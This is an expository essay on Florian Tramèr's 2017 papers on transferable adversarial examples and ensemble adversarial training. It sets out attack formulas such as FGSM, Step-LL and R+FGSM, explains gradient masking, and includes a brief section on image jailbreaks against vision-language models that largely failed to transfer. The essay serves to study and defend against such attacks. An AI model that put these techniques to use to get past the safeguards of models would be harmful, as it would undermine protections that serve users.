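# Florian Tramèr on transferable adversarial examples and ensemble adversarial training

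## Adversarial examples, transfer and what was believed in early 2017

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known cases are photographs. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly labels the altered one wrongly. Many of these pictures also "transfer", meaning that a picture made to fool one model also fools others, including models the attacker has never examined.

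In 2017 Florian Tramèr, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, was first author of two related papers on transferable adversarial examples. In April, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of transfer in the geometry of models' errors. Their paper, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, appeared only as a preprint. In May, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a popular defence that required little computation left classifiers open to transferred examples, and proposed a replacement. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted this paper for 2018. Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow, Dan Boneh and Patrick McDaniel worked on both papers, and Alexey Kurakin worked on the second.

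### How an attacker finds the change

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They randomly picked images that AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a label they had chosen. In their published examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

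Later work mostly fixed the maximum size of the change in advance. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, usually applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, a measure known as the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 16.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. A black-box attack does not use the parameters. In Tramèr's two papers, black-box attacks are nearly always transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes an example on one model (the source) and uses it on another (the target).

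The standard cheap white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It is a single formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y))

Here x is the original image, treated as a long list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and h(x) is the model's output. L is the loss, which training minimizes; it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Multiplying by ε then gives a step that changes each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

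If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could increase it more. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a linear model with weights w. A perturbation η shifts the model's output by w·η, and choosing η = ε · sign(w) makes that shift as large as possible. Its size is then εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed budget ε, the shift therefore grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so many tiny changes add up to a large shift. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

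The ImageNet experiments in this story use a variant, the single-step least-likely class method (Step-LL), which steps towards a wrong answer instead of away from the right one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y_LL))

The label y_LL is the class the model gives the lowest probability, and the minus sign lowers the loss for that class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, preferred Step-LL because of a flaw they found in training with FGSM. A network they had trained on FGSM images scored 87.0% on such images at ε = 16 but only 76.6% on unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change to an image, so the change carries information about the label, and the network had learned to use that information. Step-LL does not use the correct label, and the effect vanished when they trained with it instead.

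FGSM and Step-LL are single-step attacks, which compute one gradient and take one step. Multi-step attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) starts at the original image and, if a step changes a pixel by more than the budget allows, clips the change to the limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Recomputing the gradient lets these attacks follow a curved loss surface, and they are much stronger against the model they are computed on. In ImageNet tests by Kurakin and colleagues, FGSM produced error rates of roughly 63% to 69%, while the multi-step version of Step-LL fooled the network more than 99% of the time.

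### Transfer before 2017

Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer in 2013. They distorted MNIST images just enough to fool one network, then tested them on others. Between two small networks of similar design, the error rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Those rates are modest, but stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the errors could not just be quirks of one training set.

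Adversarial examples also transferred between classifiers other than neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST and made adversarial examples on each. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The neural network was the most robust of the five. Its error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which classifier the examples were made on, and was highest for those made on a neural network.

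Attackers can use transfer in practice. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent inputs to a remote classifier and used the labels it returned to train a substitute model. They then ran a white-box attack on the substitute and sent the resulting adversarial examples to the remote classifier. A network at the online service MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, and models at Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% after only 800 queries. The researchers had set up the Amazon and Google models themselves, on MNIST digits, and let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 77 on the 0–255 scale. A change that large would be very visible on a photograph.

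*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs and was then the usual test of an image classifier. When the aim was any wrong label, between 61% and 95% of the examples made on one network by a 100-step optimisation fooled another. When the aim was one particular wrong label, examples made on a single network almost never made another network give that label. Making the examples on several networks at once improved transfer considerably, and some of the results fooled the commercial service Clarifai.com, whose model and training data the researchers did not know. The changes were also fairly large here, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, and examples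 with very small distortions transferred poorly.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The leading defence was adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and trains the model to give them their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the formulation that Tramèr and his co-authors adopted in the ICLR version of their paper:

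min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss on an image x. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the loss at those worst points as low as possible on average (the E) over the data. This is ordinary training with each image replaced by its worst allowed version.

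The formula guarantees that if the true maximum loss for an image is small, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a deep network, so in practice researchers estimate it with an attack, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. FGSM approximates the maximum by treating the loss as linear, while PGD searches more thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their PGD-trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

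They published in June 2017, and their results were on small images. Multi-step training was harder on ImageNet, mainly because of the computation it required. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network for every image in every batch. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which reported the first PGD training at ImageNet scale, gives a rough rule that total training time is the normal time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Kurakin and colleagues were already using 50 machines for single-step training. Their multi-step attack took 20 steps at ε = 16, so by that rule the same hardware would have needed about 20 times as long as for normal training.

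Kurakin and colleagues tried training on multi-step examples, and reported that the network gained no robustness while its accuracy on clean images fell significantly. They suspected that much larger models might be necessary. Multi-step training required a lot of computation and apparently didn't help at this scale, which left single-step training as the remaining option.

### The case for black-box safety

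On its own terms single-step training worked very well. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on a mixture of clean and Step-LL images. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly, with ε = 16 for the attacks. (The multi-step figures come from slightly earlier in training than the others.)

| Test images | Standard training | Single-step adversarial training |
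|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step Step-LL | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| I-FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training reduced the network's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the network then made almost no extra mistakes under Step-LL. The training gave no protection against multi-step attacks, which a white-box attacker could use instead.

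An attacker without access to a network's parameters can use adversarial examples made on another network. To measure how well different attacks transferred, Kurakin and colleagues made examples on one network, kept those that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled another. At ε = 16, between 47% and 59% of FGSM examples transferred, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 30% to 46% for I-FGSM and only 9% to 15% for the multi-step version of Step-LL. They suggested that a multi-step attack may overfit to the details of its source network.

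From these two results they concluded that adversarial training gave "indirect robustness" against black-box attackers, because the attacks that beat the defended network transferred poorly and it had learned to resist the ones that transferred well. This mattered because a company that keeps its model's parameters secret faces mostly black-box attackers, and Tramèr and colleagues regarded black-box security as a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed systems.

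The argument that single-step examples from an undefended network would fail against the defended one assumes that a network which resists single-step examples made from its own gradients will also resist those made on other networks. Kurakin and colleagues reported no test of this. They tested the defended network on single-step examples computed from its own gradients, and they measured transfer only among networks without adversarial training. Yet in their own measurements, single-step examples were the most likely to transfer.

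Earlier results gave some reason to doubt this. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had found that their adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made on itself and 19.6% of those made on an undefended network. The gap is small, but it is the opposite of what one would expect, since an attacker with the target's own gradients should do better than one using another model's. Papernot and colleagues saw a larger reversal in the substitute-model experiments. They trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time, and the transferred one 38.54%.

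They called the cause gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer point towards the inputs it misclassifies, although those inputs are still nearby. An attack that follows those gradients fails, so the model looks robust, but an attacker who gets the right direction from another model can still succeed. Papernot and colleagues thought that training with larger perturbations avoided the problem, because the transferred attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time when training and attack both used a perturbation budget of 0.3. So at the start of 2017 it was still reasonable to think that masking was a defect of weak adversarial training and that the ImageNet result was sound. Tramèr and colleagues ran the missing test and found that adversarial examples from undefended models often fooled the defended one. Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three people who had drawn the original conclusion,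 co-wrote the correction.

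## Measurements and proofs on why adversarial examples transfer between models

FGSM gives an attacker one adversarial direction per image, the one in which the loss appears to rise fastest. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues asked how many other directions would work. They reasoned that if the adversarial examples around an image fill a large region, two models' regions are more likely to overlap, and any example in the overlap fools both. They measured the region's size by counting the mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of fixed length produces an error.

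### Counting adversarial directions

Their method, the gradient aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), rests on a lemma about how many perpendicular directions can share the effect of one gradient. Take the gradient g of the loss at an image with d pixel values. A direction keeps a fraction α of the gradient's effect if a step along it raises the loss, in the linear approximation, by α times as much as an equally long step along g. The largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that can each keep at least α is

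k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If every direction must keep a fifth of the effect (α = 0.2), there is room for 25 of them. If every direction must keep half (α = 0.5), there is room for only 4.

The limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Each perpendicular direction keeps a fraction of the gradient's effect, and the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1. If k directions each keep at least a fraction α, then kα² ≤ 1. Rotating k perpendicular axes until the gradient lies along the diagonal of the cube they form reaches the limit, because every axis then makes the same angle with the gradient and keeps 1/√k of its effect.

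To raise the loss by γ with a perturbation of length ε, an attacker needs directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) A larger ε or a steeper loss lowers α, and the number of available directions grows with the square of either. Nobody knows in advance which γ will change the label, so the researchers tried several values for each image and kept the one that gave the most errors. They counted only perturbations that the network misclassified, so a poor linear approximation could make them undercount the directions but not overcount them.

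They ran GAAS on two pairs of MNIST networks, using perturbations with a Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of 5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by about 18% of the brightness range.

| Average per image | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial directions on the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
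| Random perturbations from the spanned space that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations from the spanned space that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives the dimension of the adversarial region as about 25, a figure that comes only from the pair of fully connected networks. The convolutional networks, which are closer in design to the classifiers people use on photographs, shared about two directions.

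Transfer also depended on the search method. Another method searched for perturbations only in the small zone around each image where the network is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 directions on the fully connected source, and just 17% of its adversarial examples transferred, compared with 94% for GAAS. For 70% of the images, none of the directions it found fooled the target. A network can therefore have adversarial directions that mostly don't transfer to other networks, and in these tests the directions built around the gradient transferred best.

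Tramèr and colleagues also found large shared regions outside image classification. They used DREBIN, a collection of Android applications, some of them malicious, and reduced it to 1,000 yes-or-no features. They sorted the most influential features into groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. Because the groups do not overlap, the perturbations are perpendicular. On average they found 42 successful perturbations per application, of which 22 transferred. Flipping ten random features caused no additional errors. They did not check that every altered application would still do what the original did.

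In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues corrected the term "subspace". A subspace contains the zero perturbation, which leaves the input unchanged and so cannot fool a model. It also contains the reverse of every perturbation in it, and reversing a step that raises the loss will usually lower it. They suggested that the region is more like a cone, whose dimension changes with the budget. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) similarly treats the counts as a good indicator of the region's size but not as a basis for it.

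The same paper extended GAAS to the ℓ∞ norm, which the preprint had left as an open problem. Dividing the pixels into k blocks and applying the FGSM step to one block at a time is the simplest approach, but each perturbation keeps only 1/k of the full effect. A better construction uses regular Hadamard matrices, square grids of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows that each add up to √k. For k = 100, each row has 55 +1s and 45 −1s, so repeating a row along the list of pixels and multiplying it by the signs of the gradient gives a perturbation that agrees with FGSM at 55% of the pixels and opposes it at 45%. This perturbation uses the full budget at every pixel and keeps a tenth of FGSM's effect on average, which is again 1/√k and the best possible. On ImageNet, the resulting counts helped to expose gradient masking.

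Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured a different quantity and found a much larger dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, a standard network's set spread over about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over about 10. The set for the most robust of their 18 networks still spread over about 250. They sampled each set by starting from random noise and stopping once the network was confident enough, so a high figure partly reflects how little the noise had to change. GAAS counts the directions that lead out of a class from one particular image within a fixed budget, so its figure of 25 does not conflict with 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues offer a reason why adversarial examples exist,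 which is a separate question from why two models share them.

### Distances between decision boundaries

The size of the adversarial subspaces would not by itself produce transfer, because two randomly oriented 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at zero. Tramèr and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that different models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, lie in nearly the same positions.

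Nobody can map a model's decision boundary in full, so Tramèr and his co-authors measured along straight lines. They started from each test input and moved towards the nearest test input of another class, an adversarial example, and a random input that the model assigned to another class. Along each line, they recorded the distance to the model's boundary and the gap between that boundary and a second model's. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST and DREBIN.

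For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. In the direction of another class, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 unit of it. Some of this agreement follows from accuracy, since two accurate models must both change their label somewhere between a 3 and a 7. But accuracy does not require them to agree in adversarial directions, so the gap is more informative there.

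When both models were neural networks, the source model's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the source's and target's boundaries averaged 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96 would therefore reach both boundaries on average, and the attack used 5. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap roughly doubled to 0.63, but the total of 2.27 was still less than half the attack's perturbation. Tramèr and his coauthors concluded that adversarial training had barely moved the boundary and stopped white-box attacks mainly through gradient masking.

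These are averages, and a budget of 5 allows perturbations much larger than needed to fool the source, so we can't infer how often an example that only just fools the source would also fool the target. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the source was the support vector machine. The researchers attributed this to their implementation, which trained a separate classifier for each digit.

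### Do vulnerable models always share adversarial examples?

Given such close boundaries, Tramèr and colleagues hypothesized that if two models are both accurate on a task and both vulnerable to adversarial examples, then examples made on one will fool the other. If this were true, defenders could not make a model resist transfer attacks without also making it resist white-box attacks. The researchers proved a limited version of the hypothesis and then constructed a case in which it fails.

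The proof concerns a perturbation that an attacker can compute without any model. For a task with two classes, the attacker averages the images in each class and shifts every image in the direction that leads from its own class's average to the other's. The theorem applies to classifiers that convert an image into features and then take a weighted sum of them, as the last layer of a neural network does. It has two main conditions:

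- The classifier's weights must point roughly along the difference between the two class averages, measured in its own features.
- The conversion into features must roughly preserve the direction of the shift, so that moving towards the other class in pixels also means moving towards it in features.

If both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the shifted images fool the classifier with a probability above zero. The proof also contains an error. It bounds the effect of sideways movement in feature space by 1 − Δ, where Δ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the class difference, but the correct bound is √(1 − Δ²). For a quadratic model with Δ = 0.51, the correction raises the bound from 0.49 to 0.86, so the conversion must preserve direction better than the theorem requires.

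The experiments do not depend on the proof. The researchers trained four types of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and shifted the test images by 4 units. The digits stayed easy to read, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit behind them.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images | Meets the published direction condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
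| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the shift left three of the models with no useful accuracy. The shift also worked on DREBIN, where changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced a linear model to 65% accuracy and a neural network to 72%. I think this is good evidence that transfer occurs partly because the classes lie close together in the data, and models that rely on the direction between them share the same weakness. But the convolutional network, the most accurate model, was also the least affected, so the class averages probably explain less of what happens in stronger classifiers.

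For the counterexample, the researchers returned to the 3s and 7s. Linear and quadratic models both scored above 98% on the ordinary images, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every image. In the 3s one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in the 7s both had the same sign, so the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model cannot, because in this "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern neither pixel carries any information by itself.

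Both models remained easy to fool after training on the altered images. Ordinary gradient-based perturbations fooled the linear model, and changing the signs at the centre fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so an attacker who wanted to fool both had to combine the two.

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all accurate, vulnerable models, even if researchers designed the dataset for that purpose. It also shows that transfer can fail when models rely on different information. It does not show how often this happens with natural photographs, where nobody plants a perfect clue that only one type of model can use. It also does not make the quadratic model safe, because an attacker who trained another quadratic model on the same images would presumably find the same two pixels.

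### Shared features

The product of the two pixels is an early example of what researchers later called a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary image datasets contain many such patterns. On this view, adversarial examples transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

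In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were random. The figure was still 43.7% when every class had a fixed wrong label, so that the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify real images.

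To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made such a training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but this is the result we would expect if adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same features. They also allow for other causes, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

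Robust and non-robust features may be less distinct than this suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism inside the network, which neither the 2017 measurements nor the mislabelled images show. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one feature then disturbs others, and an attacker can combine many small disturbances to produce a wrong answer.

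They tested this on small networks with artificial data, where they could control which features tended to occur together. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they linked the features in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. It reached 98% when correlations across all the features forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. The XOR dataset had shown that the data can prevent transfer, and these results showed that it can also affect how much transfer occurs. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its features apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

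On image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that the overlap between classes predicted the structure of attacks well only when the network had a narrow layer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with ten dimensions. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) similarly argues that superposition is at least one cause of vulnerability.

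### When transfer fails

Some attacks hardly transfer at all. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 language models that also accept images. Images optimised to defeat the safeguards of some of these models rarely worked on others, although they transferred partially between models that had started from identical parameters.

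*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where the perturbation acts. If two networks give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside, any change to the input affects both outputs identically, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. A change to one network's internal representation, however, may have a quite different effect in the other. If the two representations differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the transferred effect is on average about √(2/(πH)) the size of the original, or about 3.5% for H = 512, and it is as likely to help the target network as to harm it.

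Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the experimental results were broadly consistent with the theory. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to make them, or slightly less well. Perturbations inserted at an internal layer mostly failed on new classifiers. In language models, internal perturbations transferred between versions fine-tuned from the same parent, but rarely between independently developed models.

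For models that accept images, Gupta and colleagues blame failed transfer on the component that converts images into input for the language model. They argue that it differs so much between models that a perturbed image behaves like an internal perturbation. Text attacks bypass this component, and some transferred very well in their tests, though success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. The explanation fits the results, but it depends on treating text as the true input and images as closer to an internal signal, which is easier to justify after seeing which attacks transfer. Their similarity measures are also imperfect. One gave some independently developed pairs of models a score of 0.99, about as high as for the fine-tuned versions.

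The choice of source model can decide the outcome of a transfer test. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), one attack transferred best between detectors built on the same underlying network, while another depended more on shared pretraining and training data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports strong transfer between defended systems only where their defences had similar sensitivities. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the source was poorly matched to the target. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 models, examples from adversarially trained sources transferred significantly better than those from standard sources, so a test using only standard sources can make a target look safer than it is.

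## Experiments on single-step adversarial training and the gradients it hides

Adversarial training on MNIST had barely moved the networks' decision boundaries, yet the networks resisted single-step attacks after it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues explained how both could be true. They tested the explanation on ImageNet, using the same Inception v3 network that had led Kurakin and colleagues to conclude that single-step training protects against black-box attackers.

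### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the adversarial training formula with the one FGSM produces:

min over h of E[ L(h(x_FGSM), y) ]

The network h affects this formula twice, because FGSM computes x_FGSM from the network's own gradient. Training can therefore lower the loss in two ways. It can make the network resist every perturbation within the budget, including the one FGSM finds. Or it can distort the loss near each image so that the gradient points in a direction that is useless to the attack. FGSM then produces a weak example that the network classifies correctly, even though much more damaging perturbations exist within the budget. Tramèr and his co-authors called this second solution a degenerate minimum.

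A small bend in the loss surface can mislead FGSM. Suppose the loss climbs steeply as one pixel gets brighter, except for a small dip just above the pixel's original value. At the original value, the loss increases as the pixel gets darker, so FGSM darkens it by the full budget and the image is no harder to classify. Brightening the pixel instead would have produced a high loss.

Tramèr and colleagues compared this with reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. Here the objective is a low loss on FGSM examples, and the model can achieve it by making FGSM a weaker attack.

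The argument shows only that a sufficiently flexible network has such a minimum, and training might never reach it. If training does reach it, single-step perturbations made with the network's gradients should be weaker and fool other networks less often. Ordinary overfitting would not have this effect, because an attacker could still use the gradients of a network that had merely learned to recognise single-step perturbations to make strong ones. The perturbations did become weaker after adversarial training. Step-LL examples made on the standard Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.1% for those made on the adversarially trained version.

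### The evidence on ImageNet

To see how well Step-LL approximated the worst perturbation, the researchers compared the loss it produced with the loss from a multi-step attack on 1,000 test images. Step-LL reached 19% of the multi-step loss on the standard Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, which they trained in the same way, the figure fell from 17% to 8%. These figures are ratios, so higher means a better attack, although the paper describes Step-LL as getting "within 19%" of the optimum.

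Adversarial training also made the two attacks' perturbations less similar in direction. On Inception v3, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss near the images had become steeper, and a flatter loss therefore does not explain why the attack weakened. The linear approximation was already poor before adversarial training, so the evidence for masking is how much worse it became.

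The researchers also counted perpendicular adversarial directions around 500 images, using the ℓ∞ version of their earlier method. At budgets of 10 and 16, they found no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the images. For most of the others, they found at least 90 of a possible 100. The method searches only around the gradient, so a count of zero does not mean an image is safe.

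The next table gives error rates with ε = 16 for the attacks. Two of its rows belong to attacks explained below.

| Test images | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, standard | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Step-LL, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
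| Step-LL after a random step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two-step attack, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images. White-box Step-LL raised this by less than five percentage points, while examples transferred from Inception v4 raised it by more than 14. The transferred attack was therefore stronger than the white-box one, as in the earlier experiments that had suggested gradient masking. Adversarial training still helped a little against transferred examples, which gave the standard network an error rate of 43.8%.

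### Taking a random step first

If the loss is bent only very close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. That is the idea behind R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(h(x′), y))

Here N(0, I) stands for an independent random number for each pixel value, equally likely to be positive or negative. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, computes one gradient at the new point x′, and uses the rest of the budget for an FGSM step. R+Step-LL replaces the FGSM step with a Step-LL step.

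With ε = 16 and a random step of α = 8, a pixel with value 100 first moves to 108 or 92. The gradient step then moves it up or down by 8. If both steps go in the same direction, the pixel ends at 116 or 84, and if they go in opposite directions, it returns to 100. The final change is therefore −16, 0 or +16, and about half the pixels end up unchanged.

On a linear loss, this attack would have half the expected effect of FGSM, because the random steps would cancel out on average and the gradient step is only half as long. Yet the random step made Step-LL stronger on all five ImageNet networks tested, three of which had no adversarial training. The loss near an image therefore seems to be somewhat irregular in any network. The gain was by far the largest on the defended Inception v3, where the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

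White-box multi-step attacks had already defeated this network almost completely in 2016. R+Step-LL showed that a single gradient was enough if the attacker computed it slightly away from the original input. It did better than a two-step attack, which computes two gradients and reached 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion holds only for this network, since the two-step attack was stronger on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 and on all three undefended networks.

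The random step also made the examples transfer less well, so a black-box attacker would do better without it. With the random step, examples made on Inception v4 gave the defended Inception v3 an error rate of 31.4%, compared with 36.3% without it.

One MNIST experiment came close to a controlled test of what causes the masking. The researchers trained one network design with and without randomly dropping a fifth of the input pixels during training. Without dropping pixels, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 4.3% on its own FGSM examples, 17.9% on the most effective transferred ones and 40.6% on R+FGSM examples. With it, the rates were 11.6%, 8.9% and 11.1%, so the signs of masking disappeared. The researchers suggested that dropping pixels makes the training perturbations more varied. It added little in the other designs, and the researchers did not try it on ImageNet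 because earlier work had found that it greatly reduced accuracy there.

### Training with a random step

R+FGSM gets past the bent region, which was a reason to train on it, and the researchers did so on MNIST. Their network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. For almost three years, this looked like further evidence that single-step training could not work.

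Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) changed two details in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. They drew the random start for each pixel from the whole range between −ε and +ε, and took a longer gradient step, clipping the total perturbation to that range. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
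|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training with the same speed-ups scored more than four points higher.

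Given the history, the robustness could have been another case of gradient masking. The researchers ruled this out for small MNIST networks with exact verification, which does not use gradients to search for attacks. For 96.8% of the test digits, it proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 of the brightness range could cause an error, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network.

They also repeated the R+FGSM training on MNIST with ten random seeds. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, while their own version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point. The 18.0% from 2017 came from a single run of a very unstable procedure. In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper acknowledging the new result, which they called surprising.

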